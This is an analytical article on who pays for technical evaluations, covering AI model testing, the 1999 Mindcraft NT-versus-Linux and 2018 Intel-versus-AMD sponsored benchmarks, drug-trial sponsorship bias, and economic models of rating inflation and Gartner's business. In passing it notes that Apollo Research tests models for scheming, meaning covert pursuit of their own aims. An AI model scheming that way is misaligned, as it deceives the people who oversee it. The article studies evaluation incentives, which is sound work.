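# Paid AI evaluations and the lessons of sponsored benchmarks, industry analysts and benchmark consortia

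## Who pays for technical evaluations

A technical evaluation tests what a product does under stated conditions and uses a rule to turn the outcome into a score or a finding. For a database server, the test may be a stream of simulated customer orders, and the score may be the number of orders the server completes in a minute. An evaluation of an AI model usually consists of a set of tasks, such as math problems, bugs to fix in a program or requests for help with a weapon, and a method for marking the answers. A fixed set of tasks that many people can run on many products is called a benchmark.

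Most people who rely on such results could not produce them. A company choosing between two AI models would need the test questions, engineers to run them and money for computing time. Even a careful score would only approximate how well the model will do in the company's own offices. Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality well even after buying it, as with car repair. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the abilities of AI models, for which published scores act as a proxy. According to the paper, regulators cannot observe those abilities either and rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. Running the test again is often impossible. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of reported benchmark results, 78% of the results lack at least one detail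 of the set-up that a second tester would need, most often the limit on output length.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and several AI companies have tied their own release decisions to test results. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the audits begin in 2028 and that the auditor must be "financially independent" of the developer that hires it.

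### What counts as payment

Very often, the company whose product is being tested pays for the test. That company is the sponsor, and the person or organisation that runs or checks the test is the evaluator. A paid evaluation is a test for which the sponsor gives the evaluator money or anything else of value. The definition has to be broad because evaluators sometimes receive value in ways that do not look like payment.

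The simplest arrangement is the commissioned report, in which a hardware or software vendor pays a fee for a performance study and usually uses the result in its marketing. AI companies also pay for evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.

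Payments for subscriptions and reprint rights are not tied to a particular test. An analyst firm typically ranks technology vendors for free and sells them research and advice. It may later also sell a vendor the right to distribute copies of a report in which the vendor did well. Membership dues are even less directly connected to a particular test, because the members of a benchmark consortium help fund an organisation that writes tests for all of them, and a member's dues do not buy it a score.

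A sponsor can also pay someone to build a test. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered to fund outsiders who would build new benchmarks, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 questions, which Epoch AI keeps back so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists grants to third parties as one of four ways to develop evaluations, alongside government teams, government contractors and AI companies, and warns that the line between developing a test and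 conducting it can blur.

Developers can also support evaluators in kind. OpenAI may give evaluators credits to cover their model use, which matters because a long test of a leading model can be expensive. Early access benefits even evaluators who take no money. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to unreleased models. Researchers who are accepted can study a model before others can, but they can lose that advantage if the company does not invite them again.

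Other business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates can also create a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards, using evaluators placed inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore damage a commercial relationship separate from the evaluation contract.

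Academic funding is a borderline case. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper that accompanies EvalEval's collection, acknowledges OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the supporters of one researcher, Sanmi Koyejo, along with the US National Science Foundation and several charitable funders. General support like this does not pay for a particular test of a particular model, so it is not a paid evaluation in the strict sense, but anyone tracing evaluators' funding will still come across it.

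### What a sponsor can decide

Payment matters mainly because whoever pays for an evaluation tends to make other decisions about it too. Kalkar and colleagues write that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Their affiliations include organisations that work on independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the argument, but someone does have to make each of these decisions.

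| Decision | What a sponsor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Hire a firm with a lenient record, or one without the skill to find the weak spot |
| Test | Pick tasks that suit the product, or keep the scope narrow |
| Configuration | Supply a specially tuned machine or model version, and set the time, computing budget and access |
| Number of attempts | Repeat the test, or engage several evaluators, and keep the best result |
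| Publication | Approve, delay or withhold the report |
| Wording | Choose the headline figure, the rival in the comparison and the caveats |

A sponsor is result shopping if it collects several results, or uses several evaluators, and publishes only the most favourable result. This can raise the published score even if the model has not changed. If a model's true average on a test is 70 points and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent runs will average about 73. Dave and colleagues simulated the AI market using a rule they chose to mimic how companies report in public. In each round, the published score is the higher of the previous published score and a new, noisy measurement.

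Configuration covers more for AI models than for servers. OpenAI gave outside cybersecurity and biology testers versions of its models with and without safeguards. The version with safeguards is closer to what ordinary users will encounter, while the version without them shows the model's underlying ability. An evaluator who receives only the version with safeguards cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or the safeguards are blocking it. Configuration also includes the time and access evaluators are given. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that some developers restricted what evaluators could learn about a model and gave them very little time, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

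A sponsor's influence can be legitimate. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy, and a company that shares an unreleased model has secrets to protect. A company can also influence an evaluation it doesn't pay for, because an unpaid evaluator who needs its permission to test and to publish is subject to most of the decisions in the table.

### High scores and empty findings

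The result a sponsor wants depends on the type of test. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs useful tasks, and the sponsor usually wants a high score, as a server maker does. A safety evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work, and the sponsor usually hopes the evaluator will find few problems. A weak safety test can therefore benefit the sponsor by missing problems.

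The industry's terminology obscures this difference. AI developers use the term "frontier capability assessments" for tests of whether a model could, for example, give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If the model crosses that threshold, the company's own safety framework calls for protective measures before the company proceeds. Despite the name, these are safety evaluations, and a low score is more convenient for the developer. Developers can have mixed incentives on tests of hacking skill, because a high score may attract customers who defend computer networks but also oblige the developer to add safeguards.

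### Three older arrangements

The computer industry faced most of these problems long before language models existed. For decades, vendors have commissioned reports in which a testing firm compares their product with an earlier model or a rival's. The vendor commonly helps choose the products and the workload, and can use the report in its sales material.

Analyst firms (Gartner is the best known) rate technology vendors for corporate buyers. They sell research and advice to both the buyers and many of the vendors they rate.

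Benchmark consortia, whose members are mostly vendors, write shared tests and rules and publish the results. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) covers databases, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) covers processors and servers, and MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf benchmarks, covers machine-learning systems. Vendors normally run the tests on their own equipment. Independent auditors then do most of the checking at the TPC, while fellow participants do most of it at SPEC and MLCommons.

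### Who tests AI models, and with whose money

AI has no arrangement as settled. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, says its members bring in outsiders for three purposes, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An outsider may rerun selected tests, usually those with results that were surprising or close to a danger threshold. Or the outsider may review the method, asking, for example, whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. A broader review follows the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. OpenAI used a method review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had retrained the model to estimate the worst a malicious user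 could do with it. Few outside organisations could have repeated so large an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method and results. It changed the procedure in response and explained why when it did not take their advice.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claims by different methods, which the outside evaluator chooses. It mentions METR, which has its own tasks for measuring how far a model can carry out AI research unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. Attempts to break through a model's safeguards also count as robustness work. In supplementation, experts provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for internal use. The Forum concedes that such work is less about judging safety claims.

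The sponsor's control varies widely with the purpose of the evaluation. A reviewer hired to confirm the developer's results has to start from tests the developer chose. An evaluator hired to test robustness picks the method but may still need the developer's consent to publish. An expert hired to supplement the developer's work is more like a contractor than a judge, and the public may never see the result. A reader told only that "external experts tested the model" cannot tell which kind of evaluation took place. The Forum represents the sponsors and describes what its members do or have considered, but it sets no standard for them. It says the field needs sustainable funding.

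*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of organisations that do technical evaluations. They include specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and government agencies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out who pays for AI evaluations. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their tests of new models, and traces each one to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. The list contains 519 evaluations, or about seven per card.

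Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer evaluated its own model and there was no outside evaluator for payment to influence. The other 32%, about 166 evaluations, average a little over two per card. The study describes the visible layer of third-party evaluators as thin and found that the same ones recur across developers. Some of them receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

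Funding is also concentrated. The researchers found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs significantly more often than it would if money were given out at random. Some names would recur even then, because the field has few evaluators and few donors. The finding does not show that any funder distorted a result, but it does mean that the evaluators behind several competing companies' system cards may depend on the same few sources, so one funder's change of priorities could affect the testing of many models at once.

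The 68% figure counts an afternoon's check the same as months of work, so it doesn't measure the effort or money that went into internal testing. The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so the cases of developer money they found are a minimum. Developers also write the system cards and decide which tests to cite, so the map leaves out outside studies that no card mentions. The outside literature is large. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 outside sources and 186 developer reports on social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact alone.

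## The case that sponsors get better results

Many engineers, medical researchers and economists think that a sponsor's money often changes the result of an evaluation, usually in the sponsor's favour, though tracing the money cannot show whether it did. A sponsor that picks the test, tunes its own product and controls publication can get a flattering report even from an evaluator who records every number correctly.

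Two commissioned reports from the computer industry are good test cases because outsiders soon found faults in each and a retest followed. The difference between the published and retested figures roughly shows what the sponsor gained.

### Windows NT against Linux

In April 1999 Mindcraft, a small Californian testing firm, compared two server operating systems, Microsoft's Windows NT Server 4.0 and Linux. Volunteers and companies such as Red Hat develop Linux together and give it away. Mindcraft (1999) ran both systems on the same four-processor Dell machine and used 144 ordinary PCs to send it requests. The test programs came from the magazine publisher Ziff-Davis. As a web server, NT handled at most 3,771 requests per second and Linux 1,000. As a file server, NT delivered up to 286.7 megabits per second and Linux 114.6. In its headline, Mindcraft gave NT's advantage as 3.7 times for web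 serving and 2.5 times for file serving.

In the press release, a Microsoft product manager praised the findings, but Mindcraft did not mention that Microsoft had paid for them. Mindcraft disclosed the sponsorship on page 14 of the 18-page report, as The Newtown Bee, a local newspaper, pointed out. Salon's *Microsoft's flawed Linux vs. NT shootout* (1999) reported that Microsoft had also given Mindcraft detailed advice on tuning NT for the test hardware. Salon's *Rematch at the NT vs. Linux corral* (1999) reported that the testing took place in a Microsoft laboratory, with help from at least one Microsoft contractor.

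Linux had no such help. On March 11, the second day of testing, someone signing as "Will" asked on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, how to get the best speed out of Linux on a server like Mindcraft's, without mentioning a comparison with NT. One person replied at length and asked for more details, but got none. Other users later noticed that the message had come from Microsoft's network. "Will" told Salon that he was an intermediary for Mindcraft, that he did not work for Microsoft, and that an open request would have brought him nothing but insults.

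Linux users then examined the configuration Mindcraft had published. The Linux news site LWN collected their objections in *A look at the Mindcraft report* (1999).

| Setting | What Mindcraft did | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Linux | Used 2.2.2 when 2.2.3 was available | 2.2.2 had known network problems with Windows clients |
| File cache | Left it untuned | Tuning had doubled the speed of some busy file servers |
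| Network | Enlarged the data window for NT only | Linux got no matching adjustment |
| Disk controller | Chose one with an early Linux driver | The driver had a known fault on machines with several processors |
| Web server software | Started ten Apache processes and kept one spare | A busy site would need more |
| Request log | Had Apache record each request as it came | NT apparently wrote its log only after the test |
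| File server software | Switched on a slow method of looking up files in Samba | The penalty is especially large with several processors |
| Clients | Used only Windows 95 and 98 | Samba works better with NT clients |

LWN rejected some of the complaints it received. One was that Linux could use only 960 megabytes of the server's memory, but Mindcraft had held NT to about the same amount. LWN was also willing to believe that Mindcraft had simply lacked a Linux expert.

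Mindcraft ran the test again, this time with advice by email from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and several other leading developers. The developers could not enter the laboratory, and Torvalds complained that they could only guess why the Linux results were so low. The results were not published at first. Mindcraft's president, Bruce Weiner, told Salon in May that Microsoft was withholding them until a further test could take place, but in a paper the following month he wrote that "we" had decided to withhold them.

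That further test took place in June at a Ziff-Davis laboratory. The trade magazine PC Week supervised it, with staff from Red Hat, Microsoft and Mindcraft present. Red Hat's engineers could now tune Linux themselves and use newer versions of the software. *PC Week Labs' tests show what path Linux must take* (Baltazar and Chowdhry, 1999) reported that NT still won every comparison.

| Test | Windows NT | Linux | Ratio |
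|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, April, four processors | 3,771 requests/s | 1,000 requests/s | 3.77 |
| Web server, June, four processors | 4,166 requests/s | 1,842 requests/s | 2.26 |
| Web server, June, one processor | 1,863 requests/s | 1,314 requests/s | 1.42 |
| File server, April, four processors | 286.7 Mbps | 114.6 Mbps | 2.50 |
| File server, June, four processors | 338.3 Mbps | 155.9 Mbps | 2.17 |
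| File server, June, one processor | 165.2 Mbps | 108.7 Mbps | 1.52 |

Between April and June, Microsoft's engineers found that NT read files faster with the disk divided into four parts, so NT was also better tuned in June than it had been in April.

Weiner (1999), in *Open Benchmark*, considered his firm, Mindcraft, vindicated. In June, Mindcraft first tuned Linux itself, and Red Hat's engineers then got the same speeds, within normal variation, using the same software versions. With newer software and their own settings, they improved the web result by only 14%. Weiner had already told Salon that Microsoft owned no shares in Mindcraft and was one of many clients. He admitted to mistakes in tuning Linux in April, and the June comparison does not excuse them. If Red Hat's 1,842 requests were 14% more than Mindcraft's June figure, Mindcraft's own tuning in June produced about 1,600, or 60%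 more than it had published. Newer software accounts for some of that increase, and Baltazar and Chowdhry thought that differences between the two laboratories might also matter.

LWN conceded that Linux supporters, including LWN itself, had reacted too strongly, because correcting the faults had not changed the winner. The April results correctly identified the faster system, but they badly inflated NT's lead as a web server, which mattered to buyers weighing NT's speed against the price of a free system.

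The retest could not correct the choice of test. NT's lead was widest on a machine with four processors, because the networking code in Linux could not spread its work across them. On one processor, the lead on the web test shrank to about 40%. Torvalds complained that Microsoft had selected the benchmark and spent years tuning for it. The lead also depended on the client machines. On the four-processor server, Weiner found NT 2.7 times as fast as Linux with Windows 95 clients and 1.9 times as fast with NT clients. All of these figures are accurate, and a sponsor can decide which of them a test will produce.

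Microsoft had also hired Mindcraft before. Mindcraft had compared NT with two other rivals, Solaris and NetWare, and NT had come out well each time, according to the journalist Rachel Chalmers. LWN noticed that those reports had compared performance relative to price, while the report on Linux left price out.

### Intel against AMD

Microsoft's role came out late, but the report that caused the next dispute named Intel as its sponsor on the front page. On October 8, 2018, the testing firm Principled Technologies published a comparison of eight processors in 19 computer games. Intel's new Core i9-9900K beat AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X in all of them. The timing helped Intel because reviewers with their own copies of the chip had generally agreed not to publish measurements until October 19, which TechSpot's *Commissioning Misleading Core i9-9900K Benchmarks* complained about. Meanwhile, a gaming site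 was already telling readers that the chip was up to 50% faster than AMD's.

The main dispute concerned a setting in AMD's software. AMD's processors ran in "Creator mode" by default, and users could switch to "Game mode", which on the 2700X turned off half of the processor's cores. Principled Technologies used Game mode on all three AMD chips. In *New Results Posted for Gaming Processors Testing* (2018), Bill Catchings, a co-founder of the firm, wrote that the testers began with AMD's much larger Threadripper chips, found that Game mode made them faster, and then applied it to the 2700X for consistency.

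The firm's measurements support that account. In one battle scene from *Total War: Warhammer II*, the 32-core Threadripper ran at 95.1 frames per second in Game mode and 18.2 in Creator mode. The rule suited AMD's biggest chips but slowed down the one that most gamers would compare with Intel's.

Critics also objected to the cooling and memory. The testers gave Intel's chips large Noctua coolers, while the 2700X kept the cooler AMD supplied in the box. Catchings answered that the firm was not running any chip beyond its rated speed and that AMD itself recommended its cooler. TechSpot objected to the four memory modules because the 2700X works best with two. Catchings replied that the larger processors needed four and that the firm wanted every machine to match. TechSpot also charged that the testers had loaded the memory's faster factory settings only on the Intel machines. Catchings said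 the testers had used the equivalent settings on the AMD machines, but the firm had left that step out of its published instructions for the 2700X.

Principled Technologies then also tested the AMD chips in Creator mode and published both sets of results on October 12, four days after the original report. The table gives the i9-9900K's lead over the 2700X in some of the games, using data from the revised *PC gaming processor study* (2018).

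| Game | Intel's lead, AMD in Game mode | Intel's lead, AMD in Creator mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ashes of the Singularity | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Gears of War 4 | 46.4% | 24.9% |
| Assassin's Creed: Origins | 41.7% | 12.3% |
| Far Cry 5 | 31.1% | 19.5% |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| War Thunder | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Simple average of all 19 games | about 25% | about 16% |

TechSpot was holding back its figures for the new Intel chip, so it had meanwhile done its own check with an older one, the i7-8700K. In the original report, the older chip led the 2700X by 36% in *Assassin's Creed* and by 26% in *Far Cry 5*. TechSpot measured leads of 8% and 14%. The Creator mode results that Principled Technologies later released showed leads of 8% and 15%. TechSpot had apparently been wrong to blame the memory, but it had the size of the error almost exactly right. It could run the check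 because Principled Technologies had described its method at length, and TechSpot gave the firm credit for that.

Catchings apologised for not testing both modes at the start but denied any dishonesty. He pointed out that the firm had worked for dozens of technology companies, including AMD. A hardware reviewer at Techgage also doubted that anyone had slowed the AMD machine on purpose. In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, Intel welcomed the extra tests and repeated that its chip, the i9-9900K, was the best in the world for gaming. The chip won all 19 games in both modes.

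An innocent explanation like this does little to reassure a buyer. If the testers had switched off half the cores of the i9-9900K by mistake, Intel would have had good reason to question the low scores before anyone published them. Nobody on the project had a similar reason to question a low score for AMD. Honest mistakes that hurt the sponsor are more likely to be caught in time, so the errors that remain will tend to favour the sponsor even when nobody intends it.

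These two reports are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often commissioned tests mislead. Medicine has much better numbers.

### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and researchers have compared those trials with others for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 such comparisons covering drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The review rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. The sponsored studies' written conclusions also agreed less often with their own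 results. But by most of the usual standards these studies were just as sound as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so a checklist of good methods would have missed whatever caused the difference.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that antidepressants and antipsychotics appeared 49% more effective when their own manufacturer sponsored the trial. They were also much more likely to be the best drug in the trial. Companies might pay to test better drugs or pick weaker ones for comparison, so Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against the same competitors but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

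Most of that effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen favourable doses, patients or trial lengths, although they may have made choices that her data did not record. The effect was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

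In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) puts more weight on trial design. Companies can choose a weak competitor, pick a favourable dose or stop the trial at a convenient moment, and Merck did most of these things in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Sismondo also argues that the word "funding" is misleading, because the companies and their contractors usually plan the trial, analyse the data and draft the article. Microsoft played much the same role in the Mindcraft test, supplying the laboratory, the expertise and the money.

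The exact figures for drugs do not apply to computing. A drug trial costs millions of dollars and follows a written plan, whereas an engineer can rerun a benchmark in a few hours. That probably makes selective publication easier in computing, though rivals can also check a result more easily.

### When it pays to inflate a result

Economists explain these patterns by asking what an evaluator gains and loses. Let *g* be the immediate gain from inflating a result, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *V* the value today of the future business that detection would destroy. An evaluator who cares only about money will inflate when

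*g* > *p* × *V*.

Suppose a firm's reputation is worth $2 million in future profit and readers have a 5% chance of catching an inflated report. The expected loss from inflating a report is $100,000, so a sponsor's favour worth $150,000 would be enough to tempt the firm. If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the same favour would not be enough.

A remedy could change any of the three terms in the condition. Buyers who rerun tests raise *p*. A large readership that would abandon a discredited evaluator raises *V*, and industry analysts use this argument to defend their own ratings. Having someone other than the sponsor choose and pay the evaluator lowers *g*. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under this kind of arrangement.

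Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that buyers can learn very little even from a certifier that never lies. In Lizzeri's model, a single certifier can see the quality of every product and commits in advance to a fee and a rule about what it will reveal. Sellers know how good their own products are and decide whether to pay. Buyers draw sensible conclusions, including from a missing certificate.

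Suppose, for example, that buyers would value products at anything from $0 to $100, with equal probability, and the certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays. Buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless, so every seller wants a certificate. Certified products are then worth $50 on average, and the certifier can charge nearly $50 for each certificate. Every seller pays, but buyers know no more than before. Lizzeri found that, under a range of conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only that a product meets some minimum standard. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

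In later models, the evaluator can mislead. Most describe credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond and usually charge the borrower for the rating. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) assume a single agency that knows whether each investment is good and earns a fee only when the investment goes to market. Investors do not know whether the agency is always honest or lies when lying is profitable, and they judge this from defaults. *Rating the Raters* shows that concern for its reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those ratings become its main business, it inflates some of them, most readily when its reputation is high, because it has more trust to exploit.

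Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), assume that every agency honestly reports an unbiased estimate with some random error. The seller sees the ratings and chooses which to publish, and investors take the published ratings at face value. Ratings of a simple investment are close together, so the seller gains little by choosing. Ratings of a complicated investment vary more, and because the seller publishes the most favourable, published ratings are too high on average. Adding more agencies makes the problem worse, since the seller then has more ratings to choose from.

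*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) combines the two problems. In its model, agencies have imperfect information and may inflate their ratings, sellers pay only for ratings they want to use, and some investors trust ratings without question. An agency that investors catch lying loses future profits. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more trusting investors and when they have less future profit to lose. Two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the seller can shop between them. The proposed remedy is to charge the fee before the rating exists and to publish every rating automatically.

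Lizzeri finds that competition can reveal the truth, but in the two models of rating shopping it can hide it. The results differ mostly because of what sellers can hide and how buyers interpret missing results. Lizzeri's buyers treat a missing certificate as bad news, while Skreta and Veldkamp's investors do not consider ratings they never saw.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) found a drawback to having buyers pay for certification. A certifier that buyers pay has a reason to keep the market obscure, because buyers who can already judge quality do not need its services. When sellers pay, buyers can learn about quality from a seller's decision not to seek a certificate. The argument depends on buyers noticing that decision.

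### Choosing the best of three honest scores

The effect that Skreta and Veldkamp describe is easy to calculate. Suppose three honest evaluators test the same AI model, whose true score is 70 points. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of scores will fall between 66 and 74. If the sponsor publishes all three scores, they will average 70 over many repeated tests.

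Now suppose the sponsor publishes only the highest score. The largest of three independent normal errors has an expected value of 3/(2√π), or about 0.846, standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the published score is too high by about 3.4 points on average, so readers will typically see about 73.4. The published score is too low only if all three evaluators err on the low side, which has a probability of one in eight.

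| Evaluators hired | Average overstatement if the sponsor publishes only the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |

A rival with an equally good model would appear to be 3.4 points behind if it hired one evaluator and published the result. Reviewers would find no mistake in the winning evaluator's work, because the bias comes from choosing among reports. Readers could correct for the bias by subtracting 3.4 points, but only if they knew there had been three evaluators.

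In practice the errors would be correlated, since evaluators often use similar questions and the same public tools. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors were 0.5, the average overstatement with three evaluators would fall from 3.4 points to 2.4. The same calculation applies when a single evaluator tests several versions of a product, which is one reason private testing on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, has been controversial.

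### A market with a few large customers

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and each needs new tests several times a year. An evaluator that depends on these companies risks losing many future fees when it writes a harsh report.

A small extension of the basic condition shows that the more clients an evaluator has, the smaller the chance of detection needed to keep it honest. Suppose an evaluator has *n* equally profitable clients. It will certainly lose a client if it gives that client a harsh report, but it will lose every client if it inflates the report and readers find out, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty leaves it with *n* − 1 clients, while inflating leaves it with *n* × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more whenever *p* is less than 1/*n*. A chance of detection just above 1% is enough to keep an evaluator with 100 clients honest, but with five clients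 the chance has to be above 20%.

Published models support the same conclusion. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet would expect inflated ratings wherever an evaluator earns most of its income from the ratings in which it could cheat. Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) considers a market with a few sellers who keep coming back. A rating agency there has a public reputation for accuracy among investors, but it can also build a private reputation for leniency among sellers, which can be valuable enough to make inflation worthwhile. By this reasoning, AI evaluation should be more prone to inflation than car inspection, where garages serve thousands of drivers and seldom depend on any one of them.

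AI evaluation differs from the rating models in some ways that make inflation less likely. In those models, the fee depends on a favourable outcome, but OpenAI says it never pays on that basis. This removes the most direct reward for leniency, though evaluators may still hope for another contract or early access to the next model. Some evaluators also have charitable or government money. In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, such outside income is what makes reputation effective, provided the evaluator could operate on it alone if developers stopped hiring it.

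The models also assume that somebody already knows how good the product is. An AI developer often does not know everything its model can do, and may want an outsider to find out. It can want to hear bad news privately and still prefer not to publish it, so its eagerness to hire good evaluators is weak evidence of what readers will eventually see. A missing test result is also harder to interpret. Buyers in Lizzeri's model know that a good product would have a certificate, but an AI model may lack a particular outside test because nobody has built one or because the right evaluator had no staff available.

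The biggest difference is in how likely a misleading result is to be detected. A bond that defaults exposes the agency that rated it highly. An inflated score on a capability evaluation may not last long if the questions are public, because anyone with access to the released AI model can repeat the test, although the sponsor can always attribute a lower score to different settings. But a failure to find a dangerous ability may never come to light, and the evaluator can cause one without falsifying anything, by ending the search early. For safety evaluations, then, *p* could be very small, and a good reputation would give little protection.

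Oostrom's method would be a fair way to test these predictions on AI. It would compare the results that evaluators report with and without the developer's funding, for the same model and the same tasks. The drug study drew on decades of trials in which different funders had tested the same products. System cards provide far less data because they cite few outside evaluations, and two evaluators seldom run the same test on the same version of a model.

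## The case that reputation is enough: industry analysts

A firm that stands to lose billions of dollars in future business has little reason to sell one favourable rating. Gartner, which takes money from many of the vendors it rates, makes this argument about itself. Gartner (2017) wrote of its independence and objectivity, "Without it, we wouldn't have a business." The argument works if most of Gartner's income comes from people who want accurate ratings and those people can tell when a rating is bad. The first condition holds, but these people have few ways to check a rating.

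### Where Gartner's money comes from

Gartner mainly sells subscriptions that let clients read its research and talk to its analysts. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives total revenue of about $6.5 billion.

| Business | Revenue in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insights (research subscriptions) | $5,073 million | 78.1% |
| Conferences | $645 million | 9.9% |
| Consulting | $552 million | 8.5% |
| Other | $227 million | 3.5% |

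At the end of 2025 Gartner had 13,300 client organisations for its research, 700 fewer than a year earlier. Their contracts were worth about $5.2 billion a year, an average of roughly $390,000 per client. Clients vary a lot in size, though. Vendr's *Gartner*, a price guide from a firm that helps companies buy software, gives a median of $67,300 a year, based on only 81 purchases.

Technology vendors accounted for "a little under one quarter" of the value of these contracts in Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*, or somewhat less than $1.3 billion a year. Their share has probably risen a little since then, because vendors' contracts grew by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2025 while the total grew by 1%, according to Gartner's finance chief in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). Vendors also pay to exhibit at Gartner's conferences.

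More than three-quarters of the subscription money therefore comes from organisations that use technology rather than sell it. This supports Gartner's case, because one vendor's subscription matters little to a firm of this size and because, in models of rating agencies, outside income makes a reputation worth protecting. An individual analyst is in a different position, because a few vendors dominate most markets and the analyst deals with the same people every year.

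### How Gartner makes and sells a Magic Quadrant

Gartner's best-known rating is the Magic Quadrant, a square chart of the vendors in one market. The vertical axis shows "ability to execute" and the horizontal axis "completeness of vision". Leaders score high on both axes, Challengers only on execution, Visionaries only on vision, and Niche Players on neither.

A lawsuit by NetScout, which makes tools for monitoring computer networks, made public how Gartner produced one of its charts. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2020), Gartner announced the report containing the chart in July 2013. In September it sent NetScout the criteria, a timetable and a survey, which NetScout returned in October. In December the analysts drew several draft charts and adjusted the weight of each criterion, and colleagues reviewed the draft report. NetScout saw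 the draft in January 2014 and could object to it before Gartner published the report in March.

Gartner does not need to test products to do this. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit noted that only one of Gartner's 15 criteria for rating email-archiving vendors directly concerned the product, and saw no sign that Gartner had tested products. Gartner relied instead on conversations, and *Software ranking mere opinion not fact* (Tushnet, 2009) reports that Gartner cited more than 1,000 with its own customers over a year and more than 70 with customers the vendors had suggested.

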